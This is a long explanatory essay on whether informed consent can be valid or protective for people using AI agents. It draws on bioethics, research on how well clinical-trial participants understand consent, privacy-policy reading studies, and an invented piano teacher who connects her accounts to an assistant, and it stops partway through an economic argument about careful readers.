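# Whether informed consent can work for people who use AI agents

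## What informed consent is and what users of AI agents are asked to agree to

Informed consent is permission that a capable person gives freely after being told what matters to the decision and understanding it. Surgeons need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they enrol people in most trials. Bioethicists hold that without it, a substantial intervention in an adult's body or private life is generally wrong, even when it would benefit the person (*Informed Consent*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Software companies also ask users to agree, usually by clicking a button, and some AI agents can read a user's email, spend their money and store what they said months ago. Whether the medical model can work for people who use these agents depends on what consent is for and on exactly what they agree to when they click.

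### An act that changes what others may do

The simplest case of consent involves property. Taking another person's mug without permission wrongs the owner, but a friend who has the owner's permission wrongs nobody by borrowing it (Bolinger 2019, *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*). Consent changes nothing about the mug except what the friend may do with it. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compared consent to magic because a nod is enough to change other people's rights and obligations.

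Consent is valid when it makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. It can be invalid because the person lacked crucial information, was coerced, or had no right to give the permission, as when someone lends out a neighbour's mug. The scope of a given consent is the range of acts, data, purposes and parties it covers. For example, a man who lets a physician touch him during a cancer examination has agreed only to that touching, by that physician, as part of that examination.

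A person can go along with something without consenting to it. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, describe a patient who submits to a doctor's orders much as a child submits to a school principal. The patient has assented but has not authorised anything. On their account, a person authorises someone else by knowingly giving them the authority to act and accepting some of the responsibility for what they do. A person can authorise narrowly, for one carefully described procedure, or broadly, within general guidelines.

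Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication. Hurd argues that it is an intention that the other person act. Bolinger replies that other people have to be able to tell whether they have permission, so communicating consent must ordinarily be enough to give it. The dispute has some bearing on consent given by clicking a button, because a company can easily observe the click but learns almost nothing from it about what the person had in mind.

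### The five elements

Writers on medical consent usually break it into five parts. The definitions here follow Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, with small changes of wording:

- Voluntariness: the person decides without coercion or improper pressure.
- Capacity: the person is able to make the decision, which requires being able to understand the information.
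- Disclosure: the party seeking consent sets out the relevant facts, including purpose, risks, possible benefits and alternatives.
- Understanding: the person grasps those facts and sees how they bear on their own situation.
- Decision: the person agrees or refuses.

Faden and Beauchamp thought there might be more consensus on this list than on anything else in the literature, but they warned against reading it as a definition. A physician who undergoes a procedure she already knows well, for example, can give informed consent even if nobody discloses anything to her. They argue that disclosure gets so much attention because courts need a way to assess injury and responsibility, and because institutions can monitor what a doctor tells a patient far more easily than what the patient understands.

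For the same reason, they separate consent as a person's own authorisation from consent that satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, Carol, who is nineteen, agrees to give a kidney to her twin sister after long discussion, understanding what she is doing. Her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one, so her authorisation is real but has no legal effect. A signature can also satisfy the rules without the patient having authorised anything, and hospital staff talk of "consenting the patient" when they mean getting a signature. How much a person must understand before their consent counts at all is disputed.

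### Where the model came from

O'Shea notes that for most of the history of medicine, doctors seldom thought they had to obtain informed consent. The Hippocratic tradition advised them to conceal most things from the patient. *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, which came out of the trials of physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, made voluntary consent its first principle. The research subject must have legal capacity, free power of choice, and enough knowledge and comprehension to reach an "understanding and enlightened decision". Anyone who initiates, directs or engages in an experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of the consent and may not delegate that duty.

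The phrase "informed consent" came after the Code. Beauchamp dates it to the 1950s, and serious discussion of its meaning to around 1972, when the D.C. Circuit decided *Canterbury v. Spence*, the best-known American malpractice case on the subject. Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old clerk-typist with back pain. In 1959 a neurosurgeon, William Spence, operated on his spine without mentioning a risk of paralysis that Spence later put at about one per cent. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he had lost the use of his legs. He still needed crutches when the case came to trial nine years later. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk was bad medicine because it might frighten them away from surgery they needed.

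The appeal judges sent the case back for a new trial. Many American states already recognised a duty to disclose, but most courts measured it by what doctors customarily told their patients. The judges thought this let the profession decide what patients had a right to know, so they based the duty on what a patient needed to know in order to choose. Under their test, a risk is material, and the doctor must disclose it, when a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant in deciding about the treatment. They did not require doctors to disclose every risk, however remote.

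Seven years later a national commission set up by Congress published *The Belmont Report* (1979), which sets out three principles for research on human subjects: respect for persons, beneficence (the obligation to avoid harm and secure benefit) and justice. The commission derived informed consent mainly from respect for persons. It treated the weighing of risks and benefits as a separate task, tied to beneficence.

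### Two purposes that can come apart

The two most commonly cited justifications for requiring consent are respect for autonomy and protection from harm. Asking for consent often serves both, since a person who knows the risks and is free to refuse can protect their own interests. The two conflict when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, because doctors who honour her refusal respect her autonomy but don't protect her from harm.

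Protection can also come without consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a breach of data security. Few patients could judge that danger reliably, so asking for their consent may protect nobody. Good security and good law would protect them better.

American law mixes both purposes uneasily. Under the older doctrine of battery, touching a person without permission is a wrong in itself. *Informed Consent: III. Consent Issues in Human Research* explains that under negligence, the patient can recover damages only if harm results. The judges in Canterbury's case endorsed the right to decide what happens to one's own body, but held that a doctor who hides a risk is liable only if the risk comes about and injures the patient. If Canterbury had left the hospital in good health, Spence would still have bypassed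 his choice, but Canterbury would have had no claim in negligence.

We can ask of any consent arrangement whether the agreement is morally valid and whether asking for it protects anyone. A yes to either question doesn't settle the other, since an adult can validly agree to something that then hurts her badly.

### AI agents and adaptive assistants

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out a user's task, for example by sending email or making payments. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the system plans and acts with much less human oversight than older programs needed. Software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it access to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Manus, a popular agent that can search the web, write software and make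 purchases online.

Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers thirty products, required four properties for inclusion. A system must do most of its work without continuous input from the user. It must pursue high-level goals, which in practice meant that it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. It must also be able to change things in the world, not merely converse, and to follow loosely worded instructions. The ability to change things matters most for consent because an agent can cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output.

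An adaptive assistant is an AI agent whose behaviour towards a user changes through memory, personalisation or model updates. Memory keeps information from earlier sessions for use in later ones. Personalisation fits the assistant's suggestions, tone or defaults to the individual. In a model update, the developer replaces or retrains the underlying model, so the same request may produce a different result afterwards. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on assistants with long-term access to a person's life, says that memory is valuable because it provides continuity, but dangerous because it creates a lasting and highly sensitive representation of that life.

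### Four things behind one button

Helen Marsh is an invented user. She teaches children piano at her house and manages the affairs of her mother, who is eighty-four and lives two hours away by train. She installs an adaptive assistant to answer parents who want to move lessons, chase unpaid fees and book her journeys. A screen displays links to the terms of service and the privacy policy above a button marked "I agree", which she presses. She then sees four switches, for her email, calendar, messages and a payment card, and turns them all on.

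Part of what she has accepted concerns data. The assistant can now read, store and draw conclusions from the contents of her inbox, which include her pupils' names, their parents' telephone numbers and letters from her mother's hospital. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, points out that sensitive facts can be inferred even when nobody has disclosed them. An agent that often reads messages aloud for someone has evidence about that person's eyesight, and one that schedules deliveries has evidence about when the house is empty.

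She has also let software act in her name. When it writes to a parent that Thursday's lesson is off, the parent will take the message as Helen's own. This comes closest to authorisation in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, because she lends her authority and takes on some responsibility for what follows. One instruction can set off many acts, and some have lasting effects even when they fail. Jenkins and colleagues imagine an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another, though the first restaurant still has the address.

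Helen's screen has no switch for the assistant's influence on her. The assistant will choose which three trains to show her and in what order. On bad evenings she will tell it how worried she is about her mother, and its replies will affect how she feels and perhaps what she does next. Research cited in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) suggests that digital systems can exploit information about a person's vulnerabilities and steer behaviour through the options they present. Some influence is welcome. Jenkins and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's capacity to deliberate, from manipulation, which covertly undermines it, and they show how alike the two can look. For example, the same prompt to stand up may serve the user's health or exist mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rules.

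Users are also asked to accept contract terms. Helen's terms limit what she can claim if the assistant pays the wrong person, and they allow the company to change them. These terms govern her legal position, and she could accept them all but still not want the assistant to access her messages. An agent that uses other companies' services can also commit its user to those companies' terms. *Anumati* (2026), a paper on consent between agents, states that under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, a contract that an electronic agent forms binds the person behind the agent even if that person is unaware of the contract.

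One click on "I agree" commonly counts as consent to all of this. The habit comes from notice and choice, the privacy-law model in which a company publishes its practices and treats agreement or continued use as acceptance. Helen's switches divide consent a little further, but only by account. The email switch determines whether the assistant can get into her inbox, but not whether it may remember what it finds there, reply to a parent without showing her first, or use a letter from the hospital to judge what she might buy. *ComBodied Agents* proposes a finer division, in which consent would specify what an agent may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and execute, but this list does not cover the contract.

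A user who agrees to everything with a single yes could give sound consent to some of these matters but not others. Helen may know that the assistant will send emails for her but not that it might affect her moods. To be valid, her consent must give the company and its software a permission they would otherwise lack, so that what they then do within its scope does not wrong her. To be protective, the request for consent must leave her less exposed to harm than if nobody had asked. For each of the four matters (the use of her data, the actions in her name, the influence on her choices and feelings, and the contract terms), the question is whether consent can be valid, whether it can be protective, and under what conditions.

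## What patients and research participants understand of what they sign

Since at least 1969, researchers have tested how well people understand consent forms, mostly in clinical trials. Trials are a favourable setting because an ethics committee approves the form and a member of staff usually talks it through with the patient before they sign. In *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) expect understanding in routine medical care to be no better and probably worse, because doctors may explain research more thoroughly than ordinary treatment. The trial results therefore give a rough idea of what a fairly careful consent process achieves.

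### Three decades of tests

Nguyen and colleagues searched for studies up to October 2013 that tested what trial participants, or the parents of child participants, had understood. They found 103 studies covering 135 groups of 8 to 1,789 people. A third of the groups came from cancer research. The researchers excluded studies of methods for improving consent, so the results mostly reflect ordinary practice. The table gives most of their pooled estimates. Randomisation means that chance decides which treatment a participant gets, and a placebo is a dummy treatment.

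| What participants understood | Pooled share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
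| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

On these figures, about a quarter of participants did not know they could leave, and nearly half did not understand randomisation. Whether such gaps invalidate consent depends on how much a person has to understand, which the figures can't show.

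The studies differed a great deal, so the averages should be read with care. Nguyen and colleagues pooled them with a random-effects model, which assumes that each study has its own true rate of understanding and estimates the mean of those rates. In the standard version, each study gets a weight of 1/(v + τ²), where v is the study's sampling variance, which shrinks as the number of participants grows, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between studies. Suppose one study has 1,000 participants and another has 50, half the people in each understand randomisation, and true rates vary between studies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the studies were weighted by sample size alone, the large one would count twenty times as much as the small one. With τ² included, it counts only about 1.1 times as much. The pooled figure is therefore closer to a result for the average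 study than for the average participant.

The confidence intervals apply only to that mean, and single trials can fall far outside them. Among the 14 questionnaire studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, the share of people who understood randomisation ranged from 10 per cent of rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96 per cent of one group in an American study of an HIV vaccine trial. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85 per cent of urban participants and 21 per cent of rural participants understood that taking part was voluntary. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some statisticians think researchers should describe studies this varied one by one instead of pooling them.

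The rows of the table also come from different sets of studies. Seventy-nine studies tested whether people knew they could withdraw, but only fifteen tested whether they understood placebos. Nobody can work out from the table how many people understood everything, though the number must be lower than any single row suggests.

Nguyen and colleagues expected understanding to have improved over time, but no component of it had changed significantly in thirty years. They suggest that understanding may have reached a ceiling, that more complicated trials may have cancelled out better explanations, or that investigators have not tried hard enough. They also acknowledge that their analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement. The results varied so much that a modest gain could easily have gone undetected.

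A 2024 meta-analysis was published as an update to the 2015 estimates, but the editors of *PLOS One* retracted it over possible manipulation of the publication process (*Retraction*, 2025). The 2015 estimates remain more reliable, although the newest studies behind them are now more than a decade old.

### Remembering, recognising and understanding

The tests partly measure memory. Researchers in South Africa questioned parents within an hour of the consent process, whereas the largest group in the meta-analysis, from an American cholesterol trial, was interviewed about five years after the trial. Someone who understood everything on the day could fail a test years later. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who took the test later were less likely to understand confidentiality or name a risk. They found no such effect for randomisation, placebo or the freedom to withdraw, so forgetting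 probably accounts for only part of the shortfall.

People also did worse on several components when they had to answer in their own words than when they could choose from a list. This may help explain why 67 per cent understood the risks but only 55 per cent could name one. Multiple-choice questions can overstate understanding because people can recognise the right answer without having thought about it.

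Closed-book tests have the opposite fault, because a patient deciding at home can usually look at the form. Only one of the studies in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review let participants consult the text. Even then, the share who answered correctly about benefits ranged from about 35 to 97 per cent, depending on whether they had found the relevant passage.

People are poor judges of their own understanding. In the Argentine study, 51 per cent of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 per cent scored high when tested. People who know they can drop out or ask questions also may not feel free to do so. In one American study, a tenth of participants thought their doctor would mind if they dropped out, and in a Canadian study, a tenth said they had been afraid to ask questions.

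### The therapeutic misconception

In 1982 Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz, who had interviewed psychiatric patients in a randomised drug trial, described a misunderstanding that a test of facts can easily miss. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* recounts that participants could describe randomisation, placebos and blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment) in the abstract. But when asked how they would come to receive a particular treatment, one participant answered "I hope it isn't by chance" and said that each person would probably get the medication they needed.

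Appelbaum and his colleagues used the term "therapeutic misconception" for a participant's mistaken belief that research procedures are care chosen for their own benefit. A doctor treating a patient picks what she thinks will help and changes it if it doesn't. In a randomised trial, treatments are assigned at random, and the protocol limits how far anyone may adjust them. A participant who misses this difference does not know what they are giving up by enrolling.

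People can be told that a trial assigns treatments at random and still believe that the treatments are chosen to suit each participant's health. *Could the Decision of Trial Participation Precede the Informed Consent Process?* describes a trial in Burkina Faso in which staff had explained randomisation to the families. Only 41 of 162 respondents remembered that the children had not all received the same medicine. In interviews, even people who remembered this believed that the treatments differed because the children had different constitutions or health problems. In *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents*, a study of a hypothetical HIV-prevention trial, young people understood a coin-toss explanation of random assignment well enough to refuse if they disliked one of the options. More than half still assumed that the investigator would give them whichever option was best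 for their health.

How common the therapeutic misconception is depends on how it is defined, and Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007) found in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* that researchers had still not agreed on a definition after twenty-five years. Nguyen and colleagues report that 62 per cent of participants did not have the misconception, but they define it as not realising that the treatment might fail. That is a different error from believing that a doctor chose the treatment for you.

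Investigators do not always have a reason to correct the mistake. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) reported that nobody had yet found an effective way to reduce the misconception, and that some people worried that reducing it would make recruitment harder. If it would, some participants enrol partly because of this misunderstanding.

### Better forms, quizzes and conversations

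*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve understanding, all tested in randomised trials. Because the trials used different quizzes, the review reported each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A value of 0.5 means the group with the new method scored half a standard deviation higher on average.

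| Approach | Number tested | Significant improvement | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced consent form | 22 | 9 | 1.73 |
| Video or computer multimedia | 16 | 5 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Extended discussion | 6 | 3 | 0.53 or 1.03 |
| Quiz with feedback | 3 | 1 | Not pooled |
| Other | 7 | 2 | Not pooled |

The review gives two values for extended discussion, 0.53 in its summary and 1.03 in its detailed results, both statistically significant. It pools only 22 of the 54 interventions because the other trials had not published the necessary data.

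Enhanced forms have the best results in the table, but much of their advantage comes from simulations, in which volunteers read a form for a study they would never join. The pooled effect was 2.23 in simulations and 0.57 in real studies, where it was not significant. Seven of the enhanced forms went to people who were deciding whether to join a real study. Four of these had simpler text and raised average scores by between one and three percentage points. In two others, the only change was larger type, and scores fell slightly. The only significant gain came from a study of 44 new mothers in which the researchers had changed the default, so that the women had to opt out instead of opting in.

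*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (March 2026) is a stronger test of wording. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues wrote two alternatives to a 21-page form from a real stroke-prevention trial. One had 14 pages, with short sentences, tables of risks and timelines of clinic visits. The other had three pages and followed a draft summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration had published under its "key information" guidance. Both had a reading level below American sixth grade, or roughly age eleven.

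The researchers randomly assigned 334 adults to read one of the three forms and answer 14 questions without looking back. Readers of the 14-page form got 79.3 per cent right, readers of the three-page form 69.3 per cent, and readers of the original 65.7 per cent. The difference between the longest and shortest forms was not significant. The drug's most common risk was correctly named by 68 per cent of those who read the 14-page form and 31 per cent of those who read the original. Cutting a form to a few pages therefore seems to help less than writing it well and keeping enough detail.

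The participants were mostly healthy people imagining they were patients, and no nurse or doctor spoke to them, so the effect may be smaller in a clinic, as earlier effects were. The study does confirm that feeling informed is weak evidence of understanding. Ninety-three per cent of those who read the original form felt well or very well informed.

Multimedia has a weaker record, partly because the label covers many different things. One "multimedia" trial just showed the standard form on a screen. Videos and slideshows may improve memory more than initial understanding, because some that produced no immediate gain still helped people retain information.

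Quizzes can show what a person has missed. In a 1983 trial, elderly volunteers who got a question wrong repeated the quiz, up to three times, and their average score was 89 per cent, against 69 per cent in the comparison group. But people who repeat the same questions may learn the answers and little else, and the volunteers did not retain significantly more than the comparison group later. In two small trials, staff asked psychiatric patients questions and gave them the correct answers, but the gains of about ten points were not statistically significant.

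The most encouraging result from a real clinical setting came from adding a conversation. In a trial with 230 cancer patients, those who also had a telephone call from an oncology nurse scored 83 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who did not. An extra talk with the enrolling physician raised HIV patients' scores only from 60 to 63 per cent, and group discussions with parents in Vellore, India, made no difference. Nishimura and colleagues nevertheless considered extended discussion the most consistent approach. A nurse on the telephone can notice a patient's mistaken belief, such as that the doctor will choose the treatment, while someone writing a form can only try to anticipate it.

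### Language models as writers and explainers

Writing a plain form for every trial takes time and skill, as do long conversations, and researchers have tried language models for both. The models do well on readability. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of consent forms from 15 academic medical centres from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9. In a Korean study of forms for liver surgery, however, expert reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower after a model shortened the sentences. None of the review's studies of rewritten surgical documents showed that patients understood more.

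Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials*, had GPT-4 write short summaries of cancer-trial consent forms, and an oncologist checked and edited each one. Eleven of 13 patients said the summary had improved their understanding of a study they had just discussed with staff, but the researchers did not test what the patients knew.

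The errors tended to occur where the prompt asked for something the form did not contain and the model supplied an answer anyway. GPT-4 also wrote 1,335 multiple-choice questions from 91 forms. For 98 per cent of the questions, most readers agreed with its answer. Among 78 questions that caused real disagreement, the researchers traced the disagreement to mistakes by the model in 17 cases and to information missing from the form in 18.

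Chatbots that talk to patients have had a few randomised trials, which Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, describe:

- In Turkey, patients facing coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, put their questions to GPT-3. They understood the risks significantly better than patients who had the usual talk with a physician, and were about equally satisfied.
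- In Canada, men considering a vasectomy used GPT-4 before their appointment. Their doctors rated their understanding at 8.8, against 6.7 for the comparison group, and the consultations were about three minutes shorter.
- In China, patients awaiting a knee replacement were less anxious and more satisfied with their preparation after using ChatGPT.

Only the Turkish result concerns what patients themselves understood. The Canadian scores are doctors' impressions, and a calm, satisfied patient may still have the facts wrong. The Chinese study, *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, also counted only patients who had the operation and completed every questionnaire. It would therefore have excluded a patient who learned more and then decided against surgery, although that could be a success for informed consent.

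Errors could undo some of the benefit. In one study that Dababneh and colleagues reviewed, 31 per cent of ChatGPT's answers about spinal surgery were too general and 1.3 per cent contained serious medical errors. In an orthopaedics study, 37 per cent of the 27 references ChatGPT gave did not exist. These studies tested models from the GPT-3 to GPT-4 generations. Current models are much stronger, so these figures don't show today's error rates.

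*Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* reports a test of four chatbots on common cancer operations. With one exception, they neither checked whether the user had understood nor invited questions. This fault may be harder to fix by making chatbots more accurate. Good clinical practice includes "teach-back", in which the patient explains the plan in their own words and the clinician corrects any mistakes. A developer could instruct a chatbot to do this, but randomised trials have not yet shown whether it would correct misunderstandings such as the therapeutic misconception.

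### From the clinic to the consent screen

Some of these findings probably apply to software. People can feel informed when they are not, and can treat a signature as a formality. *Participants' Comprehension of the Informed Consent in an Epidemiological Study* reports that participants in a dementia study felt compelled to sign without asking questions, as they were used to doing in medical care, and saw no alternative. Helen Marsh, the piano teacher who pressed "I agree", may have felt much the same. She might also make a mistake like the therapeutic misconception if she assumes that her assistant picks three trains only because they suit her, when the company has other reasons for the order. This is only an analogy, since the clinical studies did not test anything like it.

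Helen has some advantages over a patient. She is well, and Nguyen and colleagues found that critically ill patients were less likely to understand several parts of what they had agreed to. She can also take her time and try the assistant on something minor before she trusts it with her mother's affairs. But she has no equivalent of the oncology nurse. The company could give her a chatbot to answer questions about the terms. It might explain them more clearly than the written terms do, but it would represent a company that wants her to agree.

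Software makes quizzes easy to give. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people read the privacy policy of a children's learning app and took a six-question quiz before deciding whether to consent. Passing required five correct answers. The researchers describe a pass as evidence that someone could answer those questions at the time, not necessarily that they had a broad or lasting understanding of the policy.

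This kind of quiz needs questions with settled answers. A trial form can supply them because it describes a fixed protocol: the drug, the tests, the number of visits and the known risks. A privacy policy can supply some, such as whether the company shares data with advertisers. But Helen's assistant will decide how to carry out her instructions as it goes, and its developer may replace the model next month. She could answer every question about the terms correctly and still have little idea what the assistant will write to a pupil's parents in the spring.

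## Why people do not read online terms and privacy notices

Quizzes on privacy policies measure what people take in after researchers have asked them to read the policy, but hardly anyone reads one unprompted. Helen Marsh opened neither link before she pressed "I agree", but under the notice-and-choice approach her click still counts as acceptance.

### The American and European rules

Notice and choice began as an alternative to legislation. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, feared that privacy laws might stifle the young internet, so it encouraged companies to publish their privacy practices instead. McDonald and Cranor explain in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* that posting a policy was voluntary, but the FTC could act against a company that broke its own policy. Users were supposed to compare policies and choose the companies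 that treated their data best, and competition was supposed to improve the policies over time. This model does little to stop a company from using data in ways its customers would dislike, as long as its policy describes those uses accurately.

State laws have since added some duties. California's Consumer Privacy Act requires the businesses it covers to post a privacy policy and lets residents correct or delete their data and opt out of its sale. But King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that even this law, the most comprehensive in the country, does not prohibit companies from collecting personal data.

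The European Union presumes the opposite. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process personal data unless they have one of six lawful grounds, as Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*. One of these is consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous". Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025) applies this test to AI. "Freely given" means the person has a real option to refuse. "Specific" means they agree to particular purposes, not to data use in general. "Informed" means they know who wants the data and why. "Unambiguous" means they do something to show agreement, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Helen's one click for everything would probably fail at least the "specific" and "informed" requirements.

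But the test applies only when a company relies on consent. Another of the six grounds is "legitimate interests", which roughly means that the company needs the data for its business and the person's interests and rights do not outweigh that need. King and colleagues found that every AI developer whose policy referred to the GDPR claimed this ground for collecting data. A European user may therefore get a notice without being asked for consent.

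### What reading would cost

In 2008 McDonald and Cranor calculated how long Americans would need if they did what notice and choice expects of them. The median privacy policy among 75 popular websites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes at 250 words a minute. From audience figures, the researchers estimated that an average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. The calculation is then simple:

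1,462 policies × 10 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 244 hours a year

Reading the policies would take forty minutes a day. Lower and higher estimates of policy length and the number of sites visited gave a range of 181 to 304 hours a year. The number of sites is the least certain figure because it was extrapolated from weekly and monthly audience data.

The calculation also assumes that people should read every policy in full. McDonald and Cranor acknowledge that somebody who worries only about credit card theft can ignore sites that never ask for a card. But looking up particular points isn't necessarily quicker than reading the whole policy. They gave each of 212 people one of six policies and five multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether the company could add them to a marketing list. The median time to finish was between 18 and 26 minutes, depending on the policy.

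The same calculation can be done for Helen, who has one assistant and four connected services. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected every version they could find of AI developers' policies up to August 2025. Anthropic's averaged 3,768 words and OpenAI's 2,797. Suppose that the policy for Helen's assistant is as long as Anthropic's average, and that her email, calendar, messaging and card companies each have one of 2,178 words, the average for general software in 2019:

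(3,768 + 4 × 2,178) words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 50 minutes

Using OpenAI's average, the reading time is 46 minutes, not counting the contract terms. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) found that software licences averaged 2,277 words. If each of the five companies' terms is about that long, reading them all would add about 45 minutes.

A person could reasonably spend an hour and a half reading the terms and privacy notices for software that will handle an elderly mother's affairs, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for a single assistant than for the whole web. But the estimate is probably low. It assumes McDonald and Cranor's reading speed, which is typical of people with a high school education, whereas Tao and colleagues found that the median AI policy required several years of college. Anthropic also had 27 supplementary documents, most of them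 help articles, and had issued 13 versions of its policy in a little over two years.

Using an agent also makes it hard to know how many policies there are to read. Kochar and colleagues describe an assistant that books a trip by passing the user's name and travel dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them on to a hotel's agent. The user typically knows only the first company in the chain, so she can't read the other companies' policies in advance.

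### What shoppers and students did

Bakos and colleagues observed directly how often people read software licences, using records from a panel of American households that had agreed to install a program that logged every page they visited and how long they stayed. In January 2007, 45,091 of these households visited the websites of 66 software companies. Of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, 55 included a look at the licence, or about one in 2,200. Of the 3,534 monthly visitors who reached the checkout, 6 had opened it. The median time on the licence page was 29 seconds, though an average licence would take eight or ten minutes to read.

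The published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covered 90 companies and found that one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence. Both figures are for people who had to look for the licence. The researchers left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at the checkout, which is closer to what Helen did.

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested students as they signed up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. They told the students that their university was working with NameDrop and wanted help evaluating it before its launch. WTOP's *Social network requires giving up first-born; nobody notices* (2016) reports that NameDrop's terms allowed it to share users' data with the National Security Agency and said that users might have to give up their first-born child. Most of the 543 participants missed the clause about the child, according to Sophos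 News (2016). Oeldorf-Hirsch, quoted in UConn Today, concluded that notice and choice "is broken".

The students had some excuse for not reading the terms. They may have assumed that their university had checked them, and no court would have enforced the clause about the child. Their failure to read doesn't show that they didn't care what they agreed to. Bakos and colleagues found a similar pattern among shoppers, who were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software than those of large, established sellers. People seem to rely on a company's reputation instead of reading its terms. This is often sensible, but it leaves them not knowing what those terms allow.

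Companies can also make agreeing easier than refusing. A cookie banner, the pop-up that asks a visitor to accept tracking, may have a large button to accept everything and put the option to refuse on a second screen. Pasquale and Carter (2025, *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*) count hidden opt-outs, permissive defaults and bundled consents among "dark patterns", designs meant to trick or push people into agreeing. Kochar and colleagues write that such screens train people to agree without thinking. The share of visitors who accept a banner like this is poor evidence of how many want to be tracked.

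### Solove's structural argument

Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar, argued in 2013 that even well-informed and rational people could not manage their privacy by consenting to one company at a time. On this view, bad design is not the main problem, so shorter notices and fairer buttons would not be enough.

One reason is that a person may be able to judge one company's practices but not those of hundreds, each of which keeps changing them. The other is that many harms arise only when somebody combines data from several sources. Each disclosure may be harmless when the user consents to it, and neither the user nor the company may know what the data will later be combined with. Kochar and colleagues make both points about notice and choice, and they think the problem is worse with agents, which can draw on very sensitive data over long periods without supervision.

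Helen's calendar shows that she now travels to her mother's town every week instead of every month. Her inbox has letters from the hospital, and her card statement shows that she has started paying for a carer. Together these suggest that her mother's health is getting worse and that Helen may soon be short of money, which could interest a lender. Even if she had read all five policies carefully, she might not have foreseen this, because each one describes what a single company collects.

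Advertising gives companies a reason to make such connections. According to Kochar and colleagues, OpenAI now shows ads in ChatGPT and says that advertisers don't receive conversations or stored memories. But advertisers can put OpenAI's measurement code on their websites, where it sends data about page views and purchases to OpenAI. The researchers' observations suggest that OpenAI could link this activity to the accounts of signed-in users. To learn about this, a user would have to look beyond what ChatGPT itself collects.

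The argument about combined data is the more serious of the two, because software might one day read a thousand policies for a user, but it could not find in them a use of the data that nobody has yet thought of. The argument concerns protection as much as validity. Even if Helen's agreement to each disclosure were perfectly valid, the agreements together could still leave her unprotected.

### Can a few careful readers protect everyone else?

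Some economists and judges reply that most people don't need to read the terms. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that in a competitive market, a minority of careful buyers can be enough to protect the rest. If sellers cannot tell who has read the contract, they must offer everyone the same terms, and bad terms will drive the careful buyers away.

Whether this works depends on how many people read. Take a program that sells at price p, and suppose that good terms add c to the cost of each copy and that other costs are negligible. A share r of shoppers read the licence and walk away if the terms are bad, while everyone else buys. With bad terms the seller earns p(1 − r) per shopper, and with good terms p − c. Good terms pay only if

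r > c ÷ p

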